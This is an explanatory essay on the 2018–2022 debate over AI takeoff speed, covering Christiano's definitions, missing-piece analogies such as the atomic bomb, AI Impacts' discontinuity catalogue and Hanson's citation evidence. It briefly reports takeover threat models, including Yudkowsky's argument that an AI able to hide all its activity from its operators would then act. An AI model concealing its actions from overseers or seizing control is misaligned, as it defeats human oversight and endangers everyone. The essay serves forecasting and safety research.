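# Historical Missing-Piece Analogies in the AI Takeoff-Speed Debate, 2018–2022

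## The takeoff debate and what a missing-piece analogy claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. No takeoff had happened, so people trying to forecast one turned to history. Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers and writers argued about whether powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump or after a series of increasingly capable systems. Much of their argument was about the atomic bomb, the first aeroplane and the evolution of the human brain.

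The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare for it. If takeoff is gradual, governments will see it coming and researchers can test their safety methods on AI slightly below human level, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If it is sudden, there may be little warning, the methods have to work the first time, and whoever builds the system first could control the whole process.

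### What "slow" and "fast" mean

Most of the later debate used the definitions of slow and fast takeoff that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The word "complete" matters because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too.

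World output now grows about 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. So even the "slow" scenario has the world economy growing nearly seven times as fast as it does today for four years before a one-year doubling begins. Christiano guessed that years, rather than months or decades, would separate AI that could drive 50 percent growth from AI that could drive 100 percent. He described the opposing view as growth going from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent with no period at 30 percent in between.

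A takeoff can pass the test and still be very fast. Suppose world output follows W(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Output then doubles whenever the time left until T halves. The four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before T, and the one-year doubling runs from two years to one year before T. Economic growth over the past 10,000 years looks roughly like such a hyperbola, and Christiano thinks of AI as a further, faster stretch of it.

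Daniel Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about how AI may develop, checked past doublings of world output against the same four-to-one ratio. The years after 1300 nearly failed to fit the ratio. Output doubled over the next 300 years but had not doubled over the previous 1,200, though it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also shrunk between 1100 and 1300, so Kokotajlo thought this might be a different kind of case.

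Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the best-known advocate of the fast view, did not think the 3,000 percent figure described his position. In a chat log that MIRI later released, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay passage by passage, and Yudkowsky wrote that he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

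### Jumps, speeds and dates

People in this debate often conflated a break in the trend, a high speed of change, and a short time until AGI. Someone can expect any one of these without the others.

The working definition of a break in the trend comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which calls an advance a *discontinuity* when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. The page's example is computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. Measuring it takes judgment about how to extend the earlier trend, and the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for instance,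 went from zero to one on the first day of production, a discontinuity of infinitely many years. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every measure that starts at zero has one.

A jump doesn't have to make later progress faster, because the trend line can shift upward and then continue at its old slope. Progress can also become very fast without a jump, as in the hyperbola above, which has no break but whose last doublings take weeks, then days.

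Christiano's test measures how fast the economy grows, which can mislead a reader who takes it as a test of how AI itself improves. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part grows fivefold every year while everything else grows by 3 percent, world output starts its first one-year doubling when the AI part reaches about a third of the size of the rest. Over the four years before that, world output has grown by only about half. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate throughout.

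The date of AGI is a separate question, and the term "slow takeoff" caused a quarrel about it. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, since weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones existed. Yudkowsky thought this disingenuous. He replied that the impact comes sooner only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date than he did.

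### The four steps of a missing-piece analogy

Most technologies improve without large breaks, so a *proponent of discontinuity* (someone who expects a sharp jump in ability or impact near AGI) owes some reason why AI should be different. A missing-piece analogy offers one. It is an argument from a past case in which adding one last component turned a useless device or animal into a powerful one, and it has four steps:

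1. Nearly all the components exist, but together they accomplish little.
2. One more component arrives.
3. Performance jumps.
4. The impact on the world jumps too.

In the atomic bomb version, as proponents tell it, physicists already had the theory, the metal and the conventional explosives. When they brought enough fissile material together for a chain reaction to sustain itself, the energy released per kilogram jumped, and a single aeroplane could destroy a city. Proponents compare today's AI to the parts before they were assembled.

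The missing-piece image predates the 2018 debate. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that general intelligence might be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added", an idea he drew from the difference between chimpanzees and people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) allows for something similar. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought that making AI smarter could become very easy once researchers find one last key insight and much else is ready.

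The missing piece may be a major insight or a minor change. Christiano calls the first kind *secret sauce*, a single key insight that is necessary for AGI and quickly leads to it. A page on Issa Rice's wiki, *Missing gear for intelligence*, reserves "missing gear" for the second kind, where the final piece is minor but still produces a jump. The page's quotations from Yudkowsky support both versions, so it is not obvious which he held. People watching for signs of a takeoff might recognize a great insight when it arrives, but they would probably not recognize the importance of a small tweak.

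A critic can block the argument at any step. At step one, the critic can point to *precursors*, earlier and weaker versions that already did part of the job. If these were useful, the machine was not inert before the missing piece was added.

At step two, the critic can say that no single component arrived. In 2008, Yudkowsky conceded that this might be true of his own example, the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He wrote that enough time had passed since the two lines split for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the difference might be the sum of a cascade of changes. He added that evolution cannot literally have had a missing gear, because that requires taking a part out of a machine that was built around it. He called the evidence only a light suggestion.

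Step three fails if something else holds performance back. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, another page on the same wiki, gives computing power as the likely candidate. Researchers might learn everything important about intelligence early but be unable to run an intelligent system cheaply. The insight would then be sudden, but performance would improve as hardware got cheaper.

The objection to step four is economic, and AI Impacts illustrated it with an invented case. Suppose guns now fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew at just over 500 than at just under. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed would jump, but the value of having a gun, net of its cost, would hardly change, because the much better gun would have a much higher price. AI Impacts says that this argument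 is theoretical and that it does not know how well history supports it. The argument also assumes that people know where the threshold lies before they reach it, which a proponent of a hidden last piece would dispute.

Impact can jump even when performance improves steadily, which favours the proponents. For example, boats may improve a little every year until, one year, they can reach the next island. A proponent can therefore give up step three and keep step four. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano in 2021 was largely of this sort. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the later system's ability, and that a system with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact.

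Finally, a critic can grant all four steps and still deny that AI resembles the case. Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison this way, arguing that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that make people powerful, whereas AI developers will be. AI Impacts argues more generally that large discontinuities are rare, so although one true example shows that they happen, a forecaster still needs a reason to expect one at AGI in particular. History is less able to settle this objection than the others. Archival work can refute an analogy by showing that a precursor existed or that the impact came slowly, but an accurate history of uranium cannot establish that intelligence works like uranium.

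### The earlier rounds, 2008 and 2013

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had covered much of this ground ten years earlier, in a 2008 blog debate about what the arrival of human-level AI would do. Hanson expected something like the coming of farming or industry, with many inventions feeding one another across the whole economy. He counted perhaps four earlier shifts to a faster mode of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From these he inferred that the next shift would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubles every week to month. Later gradualists claimed Hanson as a forerunner, but he was forecasting much faster growth than Christiano's four-year doubling.

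Yudkowsky expected *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. He argued that this process should either peter out or run away ("foom"), because smooth growth between those extremes would require diminishing returns to follow exactly the right curve. The collected debate, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, also includes posts by Carl Shulman, who returned for the second round in 2021.

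Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to recast the dispute as a question about how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He borrowed a symbol from reactor physics, the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. With k below 1, the process fizzles out. For example, an AI that invests w units of work might get back only log(w), and reinvesting that would add almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, the economy speeds up gradually, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. With k far above 1, there is an explosion. He noted in a footnote that he did not intend an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

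He did treat human evolution as evidence, however. He read the fossil record as showing that larger gains in intelligence had not required ever longer periods of natural selection, and concluded that returns on improving minds do not fall off steeply. His objection to Hanson's method was about the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to make a forecast. Hanson chose economic transitions, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and someone online chose prophecies of a new world, all of which have failed. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He proposed modeling the causes behind the curves instead, though he granted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

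### Who took part, and when

The main gradualists were Christiano, Hanson and Katja Grace, who led the work at AI Impacts. In this debate, a *gradualist* expects slightly weaker AI with nearly as much impact to come before powerful AI. By Alexander's account, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he was less partisan than the label suggests. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, took the other side. Bensinger argued that the properties of AGI are a question for computer science and that we can learn little about them from the impact of the first telescope. He also edited and posted *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the chat logs that make up most of the later record.

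Several others joined the logged discussions. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Richard Ngo at OpenAI, and Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, where he had moved. MIRI deliberately kept the transcripts raw, so they are good evidence of what people thought in the moment but not of their most careful views.

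The main texts, in order:

- 24 February 2018: Christiano posts *Takeoff speeds*. AI Impacts' page on discontinuities dates from the same period.
- 2019: Hanson uses citation counts to ask how *lumpy* innovation is, that is, how far progress comes in a few large steps.
- 2020: AI Impacts reports on its search for sudden jumps in past technologies. Ngo (2020), in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, takes up Christiano's answer to the evolutionary example.
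- 14 September 2021: Yudkowsky comments live on *Takeoff speeds*, and Christiano then joins him. Cotra and Shulman enter within eight days, and a larger group argues about technology forecasting from 23 September to 2 October.
- 22 November 2021: MIRI (2021) publishes the first Christiano–Yudkowsky transcript. The two go on exchanging messages until 27 November.
- End of February 2022: the last transcripts appear, as MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announces. A public question session follows on 2 March, which *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022) advertises with Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky answering.
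- 4 April 2022: Alexander's summary brings the dispute to a much wider readership.

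## The 2018 case for gradual progress and the request for historical examples

On 24 February 2018, two gradualists published collections of the arguments for a sudden takeoff and their reasons for doubting them. One was Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*, and the other was the AI Impacts page on discontinuities, which Grace (2018) introduced in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, noting that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time". Grace was disappointed that years of debate had changed so few minds, and hoped it would help to write down the evidence, much of which existed only in private conversations.

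Christiano started with a general argument for gradual progress and then asked whether anything special about AI makes the argument fail, while AI Impacts started by counting past jumps in progress.

### Christiano's basic argument

The argument is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would make the economy grow almost as fast, and would give its owners almost as much military power.
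3. So AI will already have transformed the world by the time the incredibly intelligent one exists.

Christiano defended the claim that a worse AI comes first by pointing out that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than how to do the thing itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a later LessWrong post, argues that if people can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years. Its reason is that nearly all technologies combine many small innovations, and leaving out a few usually still gives a fairly good result. Each innovation may start working abruptly, but overall progress looks smooth.

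The post uses guns as its example of the normal case. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus, which had arrived by the 15th century, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. The post allows two exceptions: a technology that few people are working on, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row, and a technology that does nothing until all its parts are in place. It treats the first aeroplane mainly as an example of the first exception and the atomic bomb as an example of the second.

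Christiano also appealed to history, writing in a short summary of the essay that the basic argument had a great track record and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception. He did not list the successes. He wrote that he would be "pretty persuaded" if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a jump.

That is a demanding standard, because the case for a nuclear jump rested on physics. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* compares the energy stored in various fuels and explosives and concludes that even the worst nuclear weapon anyone could invent would far outdo any chemical one. Christiano's rough understanding, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, was that even this jump took years, about four to make the weapons and another four for them to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

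Most of the essay responds to arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time, and many of Christiano's replies repeat his basic argument. One argument is that an AI that improves itself will pull far ahead of everyone else. Christiano replies that an AI only passably good at improving itself will come first. Another is that powerful AI will spread through the economy much faster than today's AI does. He replies that there will be AI with intermediate deployment times in between. A third is that AI might cross a threshold of *universality*, beyond which it can learn anything given enough time. He replies that if universality is so useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak.

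His reply about training costs was that if someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world". The owner of that earlier AI would have had six months of absurd profits.

These replies therefore give the basic argument little independent support. If that argument fails for AI in general, it probably fails for self-improvement too, a point Yudkowsky pressed hardest in 2021. He returned to his comparison with chain reactions, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly equal but produce completely different behaviour. He granted that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but thought it might come only a month before, or an hour.

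### The request

Christiano answered the secret-sauce argument by appealing to history. He wrote that it did not seem common for a technology to depend on one key insight in this way, and that he saw no reason for AGI to be more like this than other technologies, unless one already accepts another argument for a fast takeoff. He added that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights and seemed to be the closest analogies to AGI. He then asked those who expected a fast takeoff for "some canonical examples", to the extent that history informed their views, so that both sides could discuss the same cases.

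Readers offered some possible examples. One suggested that secret sauce could be the discovery that people have been solving a problem with the wrong kind of algorithm, one whose running time grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. A better algorithm could then suddenly make typical problems a hundred times faster to solve. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with significant economic impact. He said that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common, and a bit if there were even one. The reader then offered public-key cryptography as a probable example, the fast Fourier transform as a doubtful one, and MP3 audio compression as a case with large economic effects, but thought that MP3 was more of an engineering advance.

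Another reader proposed matrix multiplication, where a series of insights had cut the number of steps. Christiano answered that Strassen's algorithm, the best known of these, is slower than the textbook method for most reasonably sized matrices. Neither exchange produced an example that both sides accepted.

### The AI Impacts catalogue

AI Impacts set out to estimate how likely a large jump is for any technology before asking about AI. By early 2018, it had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress and knew of several other likely ones. Its page lists nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes". Only nuclear weapons seemed arguably very important.

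The count of "about five" is hard to interpret without knowing how many trends the researchers examined, and their search was unfinished. AI Impacts' later *Discontinuous progress investigation* found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, but it mostly covered cases that seemed likely to contain one, so its count does not give a rate for technology in general either.

AI Impacts also counted jumps only in measures that are natural and desirable, leaving out those that nobody was trying to improve. This is reasonable if many people are working towards AGI, but the count is less reassuring if the last piece comes from an approach that few people took seriously.

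The page then goes through eleven arguments that AGI is special, and for most of them it gives the findings that would strengthen the argument. It concludes that none is convincing but that the question is open. Several of the arguments are directly relevant to missing-piece analogies.

The "one algorithm" argument is that if intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find it in very few steps, each a huge advance. AI Impacts replied that society has invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so simple inventions cannot produce them often. The strength of this reply depends on how many past inventions were as simple and valuable as intelligence would be on this view. Suppose that ten of 1,000 past inventions produced a large jump. If 500 were simple and valuable, at most 2 percent of those produced one. If only 20 were, as many as half of them could have. AI Impacts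 partly anticipated this problem, writing that someone who thinks society has not invented such simple things before needs a strong reason to believe that intelligence would be the first, and that it knew of none.

According to the page, researchers may already have the algorithm, perhaps in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. If so, the remaining progress would depend mostly on hardware, and one would traditionally expect it to be gradual.

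The "starting high" argument is that the first AGI might arrive with a large amount of something important. Every measure of a new technology starts at zero, and some jump straight to a large number. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had first built one an atom wide or slightly larger than an albatross. AI Impacts answered that when a new quality matters, people were usually already pursuing the same goal by other means. If AGI had a new trait that could revolutionize the economy, older measures such as the ability to turn resources into profit would jump too, but jumps in important older measures are rare. AI Impacts conceded that it might have systematically overlooked very broad measures.

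Later work by AI Impacts on major inventions supports this reply. Nearly all the new technologies its author looked at had little practical use in their first version, though the author had not tested this pattern rigorously. But the author also found that technologies improve very quickly after the first version, which is less favorable to gradualists because the period in which only a slightly worse version exists could be short.

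Under this heading, AI Impacts also mentioned the claim that AGI is unlikely to come in versions that work but work badly. This is the missing-piece argument, and AI Impacts wrote that it did not understand the reasons for it well enough to relay them. It guessed that the necessary insights might be so few that anyone with part of AGI would soon have all of it, or that the precursors might be useless, as half a word processor is. It also observed that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than humans, then humans show that lesser general intelligences can work.

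**Deployment scaling.** Once developers have one AGI they can copy it cheaply, so the world might suddenly contain a vast number. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can run on millions of machines at once, but on each it replaces a slightly worse one. AI Impacts conceded that human-level AI software, if it appeared in 2018, would be much better than whatever computers were already doing and might spread very fast. But that assumes a jump in the software itself, which copying would only amplify.

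### The gun example, worked through

The *payoff thresholds* argument is that a small improvement can have a large payoff if it crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat can suddenly reach the next island. AI Impacts responded with a hypothetical example of a faster gun.

Suppose an ordinary gun fires at 100 metres per second, costs 1 unit and has a usefulness of 1, while a gun that fires at just over 500 has a usefulness of 100. At first the fast gun costs at least 200 units to make, so it provides half as much usefulness per unit of cost as ordinary guns, and nobody makes it. Methods improve, and the cost falls to 150, then 120, then 99, when the fast gun is just worth making. The speed of the best gun then jumps from 100 to just over 500 in one step, which would appear as a large discontinuity in a history of bullet speeds. But usefulness per unit of cost rises only from 1 to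 about 1.01, then climbs gradually, reaching 2 when the cost has fallen to 50.

The calculation assumes that the cost falls gradually while makers watch for the moment when the fast gun becomes worthwhile. If the discovery of a missing piece cut the cost from 1,000 units to 5 overnight, usefulness per unit of cost would jump twentyfold, because nobody could have bought the fast gun at 99 on the way. So the example is a good answer if the claim is only that the rewards have a threshold, but it does not answer the claim that knowledge itself arrives all at once.

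Value for money also measures only what a technology is worth to its buyer. The owner of the first boat to reach the island may barely recover its cost, yet the islanders' situation changes completely when it lands. AI Impacts wanted to know about discontinuities partly because one group might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of the world, so the islanders' point of view matters. The page supports its reasoning with the example of nuclear weapons, which were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The jump in explosive power is probably more important to a government whose enemy has the bomb.

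### The first replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky and Soares replied briefly in 2018, and Bensinger collected their remarks as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Yudkowsky welcomed Grace's page but had trouble telling which of its arguments estimated how much progress a given amount of effort produces, and which simply put AI in a reference class and placed a heavy burden of proof on anyone who objected.

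Soares thought that the word "discontinuity" misdescribed his position. He said that people would build AI systems in different ways, and that each system would improve along its own curve. Some curves would be very steep at the start, as Google's search engine's was when it went from not working to working a little. Sometimes a new system would surpass all human knowledge "in an afternoon" shortly after it started running.

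Soares's example was AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed after its champion-beating Go program, AlphaGo. He said that nobody claims AlphaZero made huge leaps during its training, but that it wasn't just AlphaGo with a little more training either. Its designers had taken the architecture apart and rebuilt it, and the new system learned on a much steeper curve. Soares saw the real disagreement as whether most of the improvement in early AGI comes from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones.

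Grace answered that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the system before it. A jump during training would matter only if it made the new system much better than the last one.

That resolves most of the disagreement over the word and leaves a question about timing. A system on a steeper curve may well start out worse than its rivals, as the basic argument predicts, but this makes no difference if it improves fast enough. If it starts with 1 percent of their ability and doubles every day, it overtakes them within a week and is more than 160 times as capable after two weeks.

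Christiano replied to this in 2021, in the conversation with Yudkowsky. He agreed that a new competitor with a faster rate of progress can produce giant wins. But he said the important question is whether people adopt the new approach when it is already a big leap forward or when it is still slightly worse than its predecessor, and he was betting on the latter. He thought someone would have found and developed a slower version of the steep curve years earlier.

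MIRI did not produce a full rebuttal in the meantime. In 2019 someone asked publicly where the replies to Christiano and AI Impacts were, and Bensinger said that MIRI had not had the time and that its silence did not mean agreement. He offered what he called an unfair caricature of the dispute. In it, two people in the early 20th century, neither of whom understands nuclear physics, argue about how strong a chain-reaction bomb would be. One thinks of it as an improved TNT and the other as a small Sun, so they disagree about how big the jump will be. He added that he was using the bomb only to illustrate the disagreement, not to argue that AGI will be discontinuous because some technologies are.

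### Yudkowsky's list

Three and a half years after the essay, Yudkowsky went through it live in a chat channel, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) preserve the result. When he reached the request for canonical examples, he answered with a list:

- humans and chimpanzees, which he named twice because he thought the case showed what kinds of minds are possible
- fission weapons
- AlphaGo
- the Wright brothers, for their focus on stability and their wind tunnel
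- AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins
- Transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models, as the key to predicting text

Half of the six examples are AI systems or techniques, so they address Christiano's claim that past AI had depended little on key insights. But few of the six fit his description of secret sauce as a single key insight. Transformers come closest. The wind tunnel, for example, is a research method. Yudkowsky described AlphaFold 2 as many pieces with scattered precedents, and said the secret was that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also said that AlphaGo contained very little new technique compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go.

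The examples illustrate a looser claim, that a small or recombined difference in technology can produce a large difference in results. Yudkowsky needs only this claim, but it is harder to check, because almost any success looks like a small change to something if its history is studied closely enough. Six successes picked out afterwards also cannot show how often such things happen, so the list does not conflict with AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. Yudkowsky used human evolution differently, as proof that minds with this property can exist. "It is possible to build humans", he wrote, and developers might come across a similar design before weaker AI has had time to spread through the economy.

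Later in the same conversation, he tried a purer version of the missing piece, an electrical device that does nothing until someone attaches the plug. He at once dismissed this as a bad analogy and suggested a better one, in which an AI system starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this will happen all the time to individual projects. They disagreed about the state of the art, where Christiano did not expect it because the leading projects have already used the easy improvements.

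### The 95 percent objection

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the inference that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. He thought the whole essay relied on the intuition that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. He could think of many cases where this is false and had trouble finding one where it is clearly true. He asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10 percent of its market value, and which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10 percent as many transactions. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" and nowhere near 10 percent of the effect on the environment.

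The business cases are weaker than they look because customers tend to gather around one online shop or one currency, so a close rival may earn almost nothing even if its product is nearly as good. The precursor in Christiano's argument comes before the better system and doesn't face that competition, so the relevant comparison is the precursor's own earlier earnings. Yudkowsky partly granted this. He allowed that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest product, if they can find a niche without too much regulation, but he did not think this would save anyone.

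His other objection is stronger because it applies even if ability improves smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait, while an AI that can hide all of it can act. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes years. In both cases, something outside the AI determines whether a small gain in ability has a large effect or none.

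Christiano replied that he had no strong view about precursors with 90 percent of the technology. He claimed that whatever the final system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If one system could go "foom" in a day, then some years earlier another could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to do it. He expected a project's value to be somewhat related to its cost. A project picked out because it succeeded might be worth ten times what its developers spent on it, but a much higher return would surprise him.

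### Which claim does the work

That reply changes what "slightly worse" means, and the basic argument looks different under each meaning.

If "slightly worse" means having slightly less of the technology, the claim that a worse AI comes first is safe. Yudkowsky accepted it, saying that one can always find precursors by searching the history hard enough. The argument then depends entirely on the claim about impact, which Yudkowsky's counterexamples target. If "slightly worse" means able to do slightly less, the claim about impact is easier to believe, though thresholds such as concealment and regulation could still make it false. But the claim that such an AI comes first then means that ability rises without large jumps, which is most of what Christiano set out to show.

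The argument also depends on how early the weaker AI arrives. If AI is to drive the four-year doubling that makes a takeoff slow by Christiano's definition, the weaker AI must be at work in the economy at least four years before the one-year doubling starts. A precursor that appeared only six months earlier would still come "before," but the takeoff would be fast. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano used "before" to mean five years before, not five days, without saying so.

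In the three-step argument, Christiano only asserts that the slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. Elsewhere he gives some support for this. He appeals to the historical track record, though without listing cases. He answers the chimpanzee example by saying that developers will be trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. He also gives the example of an investor who raises half the money six months earlier. That example is a good reason to expect people to try to build the weaker system as soon as it would be profitable. It does not show that half the money buys an AI that can transform the world, because half of a device that needs all its parts does not work.

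Yudkowsky went further and called the essay a long filibuster for smooth progress. He suggested imagining a reverse essay that takes a fast takeoff as the default and patiently shows that each argument for a slow one might fail. The complaint is fair to the essay, which treats gradual progress as the default without examining particular technologies that progressed gradually. It is less fair to AI Impacts, which at least tried to count historical cases. Even an unfinished count gives some reason to start from a low probability of a jump, and Yudkowsky offered no figure of his own.

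A low starting probability can still rise with evidence about AI in particular. If AGI needs hundreds of innovations of roughly equal size, leaving out a few gives a slightly worse AGI that is still useful, and Christiano's argument applies much as it does to guns. If AGI needs a few large innovations, or if nothing works until the last one is in place, the slightly worse AGI may be a research prototype that nobody can sell.

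## Citation counts as evidence about the size of innovations

Whether Christiano's basic argument applies to AGI depends partly on how large the remaining innovations are. Hanson thought the usual size of innovations was some evidence about this, and he measured size by how often researchers cite the papers that announce them.

### From a large innovation to a local takeoff

Hanson made the argument in March 2018 in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed with people worried about AI that change would be rapid once machines could replace most workers, but he expected the change to spread across the world. They seemed to expect one system to pull away from all the others. The main reason he could see for expecting that was unusually lumpy progress in AI. His reasoning went as follows:

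1. One team can get far ahead of the rest only if it finds an unusually large innovation.
2. In most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones.
3. Larger innovations attract more citations, and the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in every field.
4. So unless AI's citations look different, AI is probably no lumpier than other research.

Hanson allowed exceptions to the second step, naming nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He also said citations could change his mind, because they should already show if machine learning was much lumpier than other fields, even if only in the previous five years. He expected that they would not.

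Hanson was partly responding to Yudkowsky, who had offered AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that discarded human knowledge of the game, as evidence of lumpiness. Hanson answered that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquake sizes, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. That is right if the earlier estimate gave large events a fair chance, but a single large event would discredit an estimate that had made it nearly impossible.

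Lumpiness also affects how early people should start to prepare, as Hanson explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019. Suppose AGI is two centuries away on average. If it comes as one lump that could turn up at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, including next year, and Hanson granted that this would justify working on the problem now. If it is the sum of many small steps, the total time might vary by only about 10 percent, and people who are halfway there can be fairly sure they will not finish within five years.

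### Lumpy innovations and lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019), Hanson compared his argument with a similar one by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of many specific services, such as translation or software testing, often supplied by separate firms. He also argued that no single service would have a task broad enough to require taking over the world. Hanson pointed out that Drexler's argument was about the lumpiness of tasks, while his own was about the lumpiness of innovation.

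Drexler's critics thought efficiency would favour large lumps. Shah argued that in computer vision and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from designed parts. He expected that a single general agent, once someone could build one, would outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Hanson compared this to Marx's expectation that each industry would end up with one giant monopolist. Economists have since studied at length when a firm should make something rather than buy it, and Hanson reported that most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

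Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. Thousands of small innovations could add up to one general system that does nearly every task, in which case Hanson would be right about innovation and Drexler wrong about services. A thousand competing firms could also use a single great insight once it is published. Citation data are evidence only for or against Hanson's claim.

### The study behind the claim

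Hanson took his evidence from a 2018 article in the journal *Science*, but the result is older. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) examined 14 fields, from agricultural economics to nuclear physics, in Web of Science, a database of journal articles. Most of the articles dated from 1999, but the paper also included articles from 1990 and 2004 for haematology, neuroimaging and nuclear physics.

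An article with 100 citations is about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. Radicchi and his co-workers divided each article's count by the average for its field and year, which made the distributions for different fields nearly identical. A *lognormal* distribution fits them well, so the logarithms of the adjusted counts roughly follow a bell curve. With the average fixed at 1, the only number left to estimate is σ², the variance of the logarithms, which measures how unequal the citations are. Fitting all fields together gave a σ² of 1.3.

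The individual fields ranged from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anaesthesiology. Mathematics and the one computer science category, cybernetics, both came out at 1.3. As Hanson remarked in the interview, mathematics has an ordinary distribution even though its results look more like a few deep insights than those of any other field.

A larger test gave the claim only limited support. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, compared 184 fields using about 750,000 articles from 1999. If the rescaled distribution were the same in every field, about 10 percent of each field's articles would belong to the top 10 percent overall. Chance alone should put about 13 fields below 9 percent or above 11 percent, but 55 fell outside that range. The shares ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in the materials science of paper and wood.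 Much of the variation came from uncited articles, which the 2008 study had left out. Without them, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, against about 14 expected by chance.

Waltman and colleagues found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations over three years instead of ten, though a five-year count changed little. This complicates Hanson's suggestion of looking at the last five years of machine learning, because the newest papers have had hardly any time to collect citations, and that alone could make a field look unusual.

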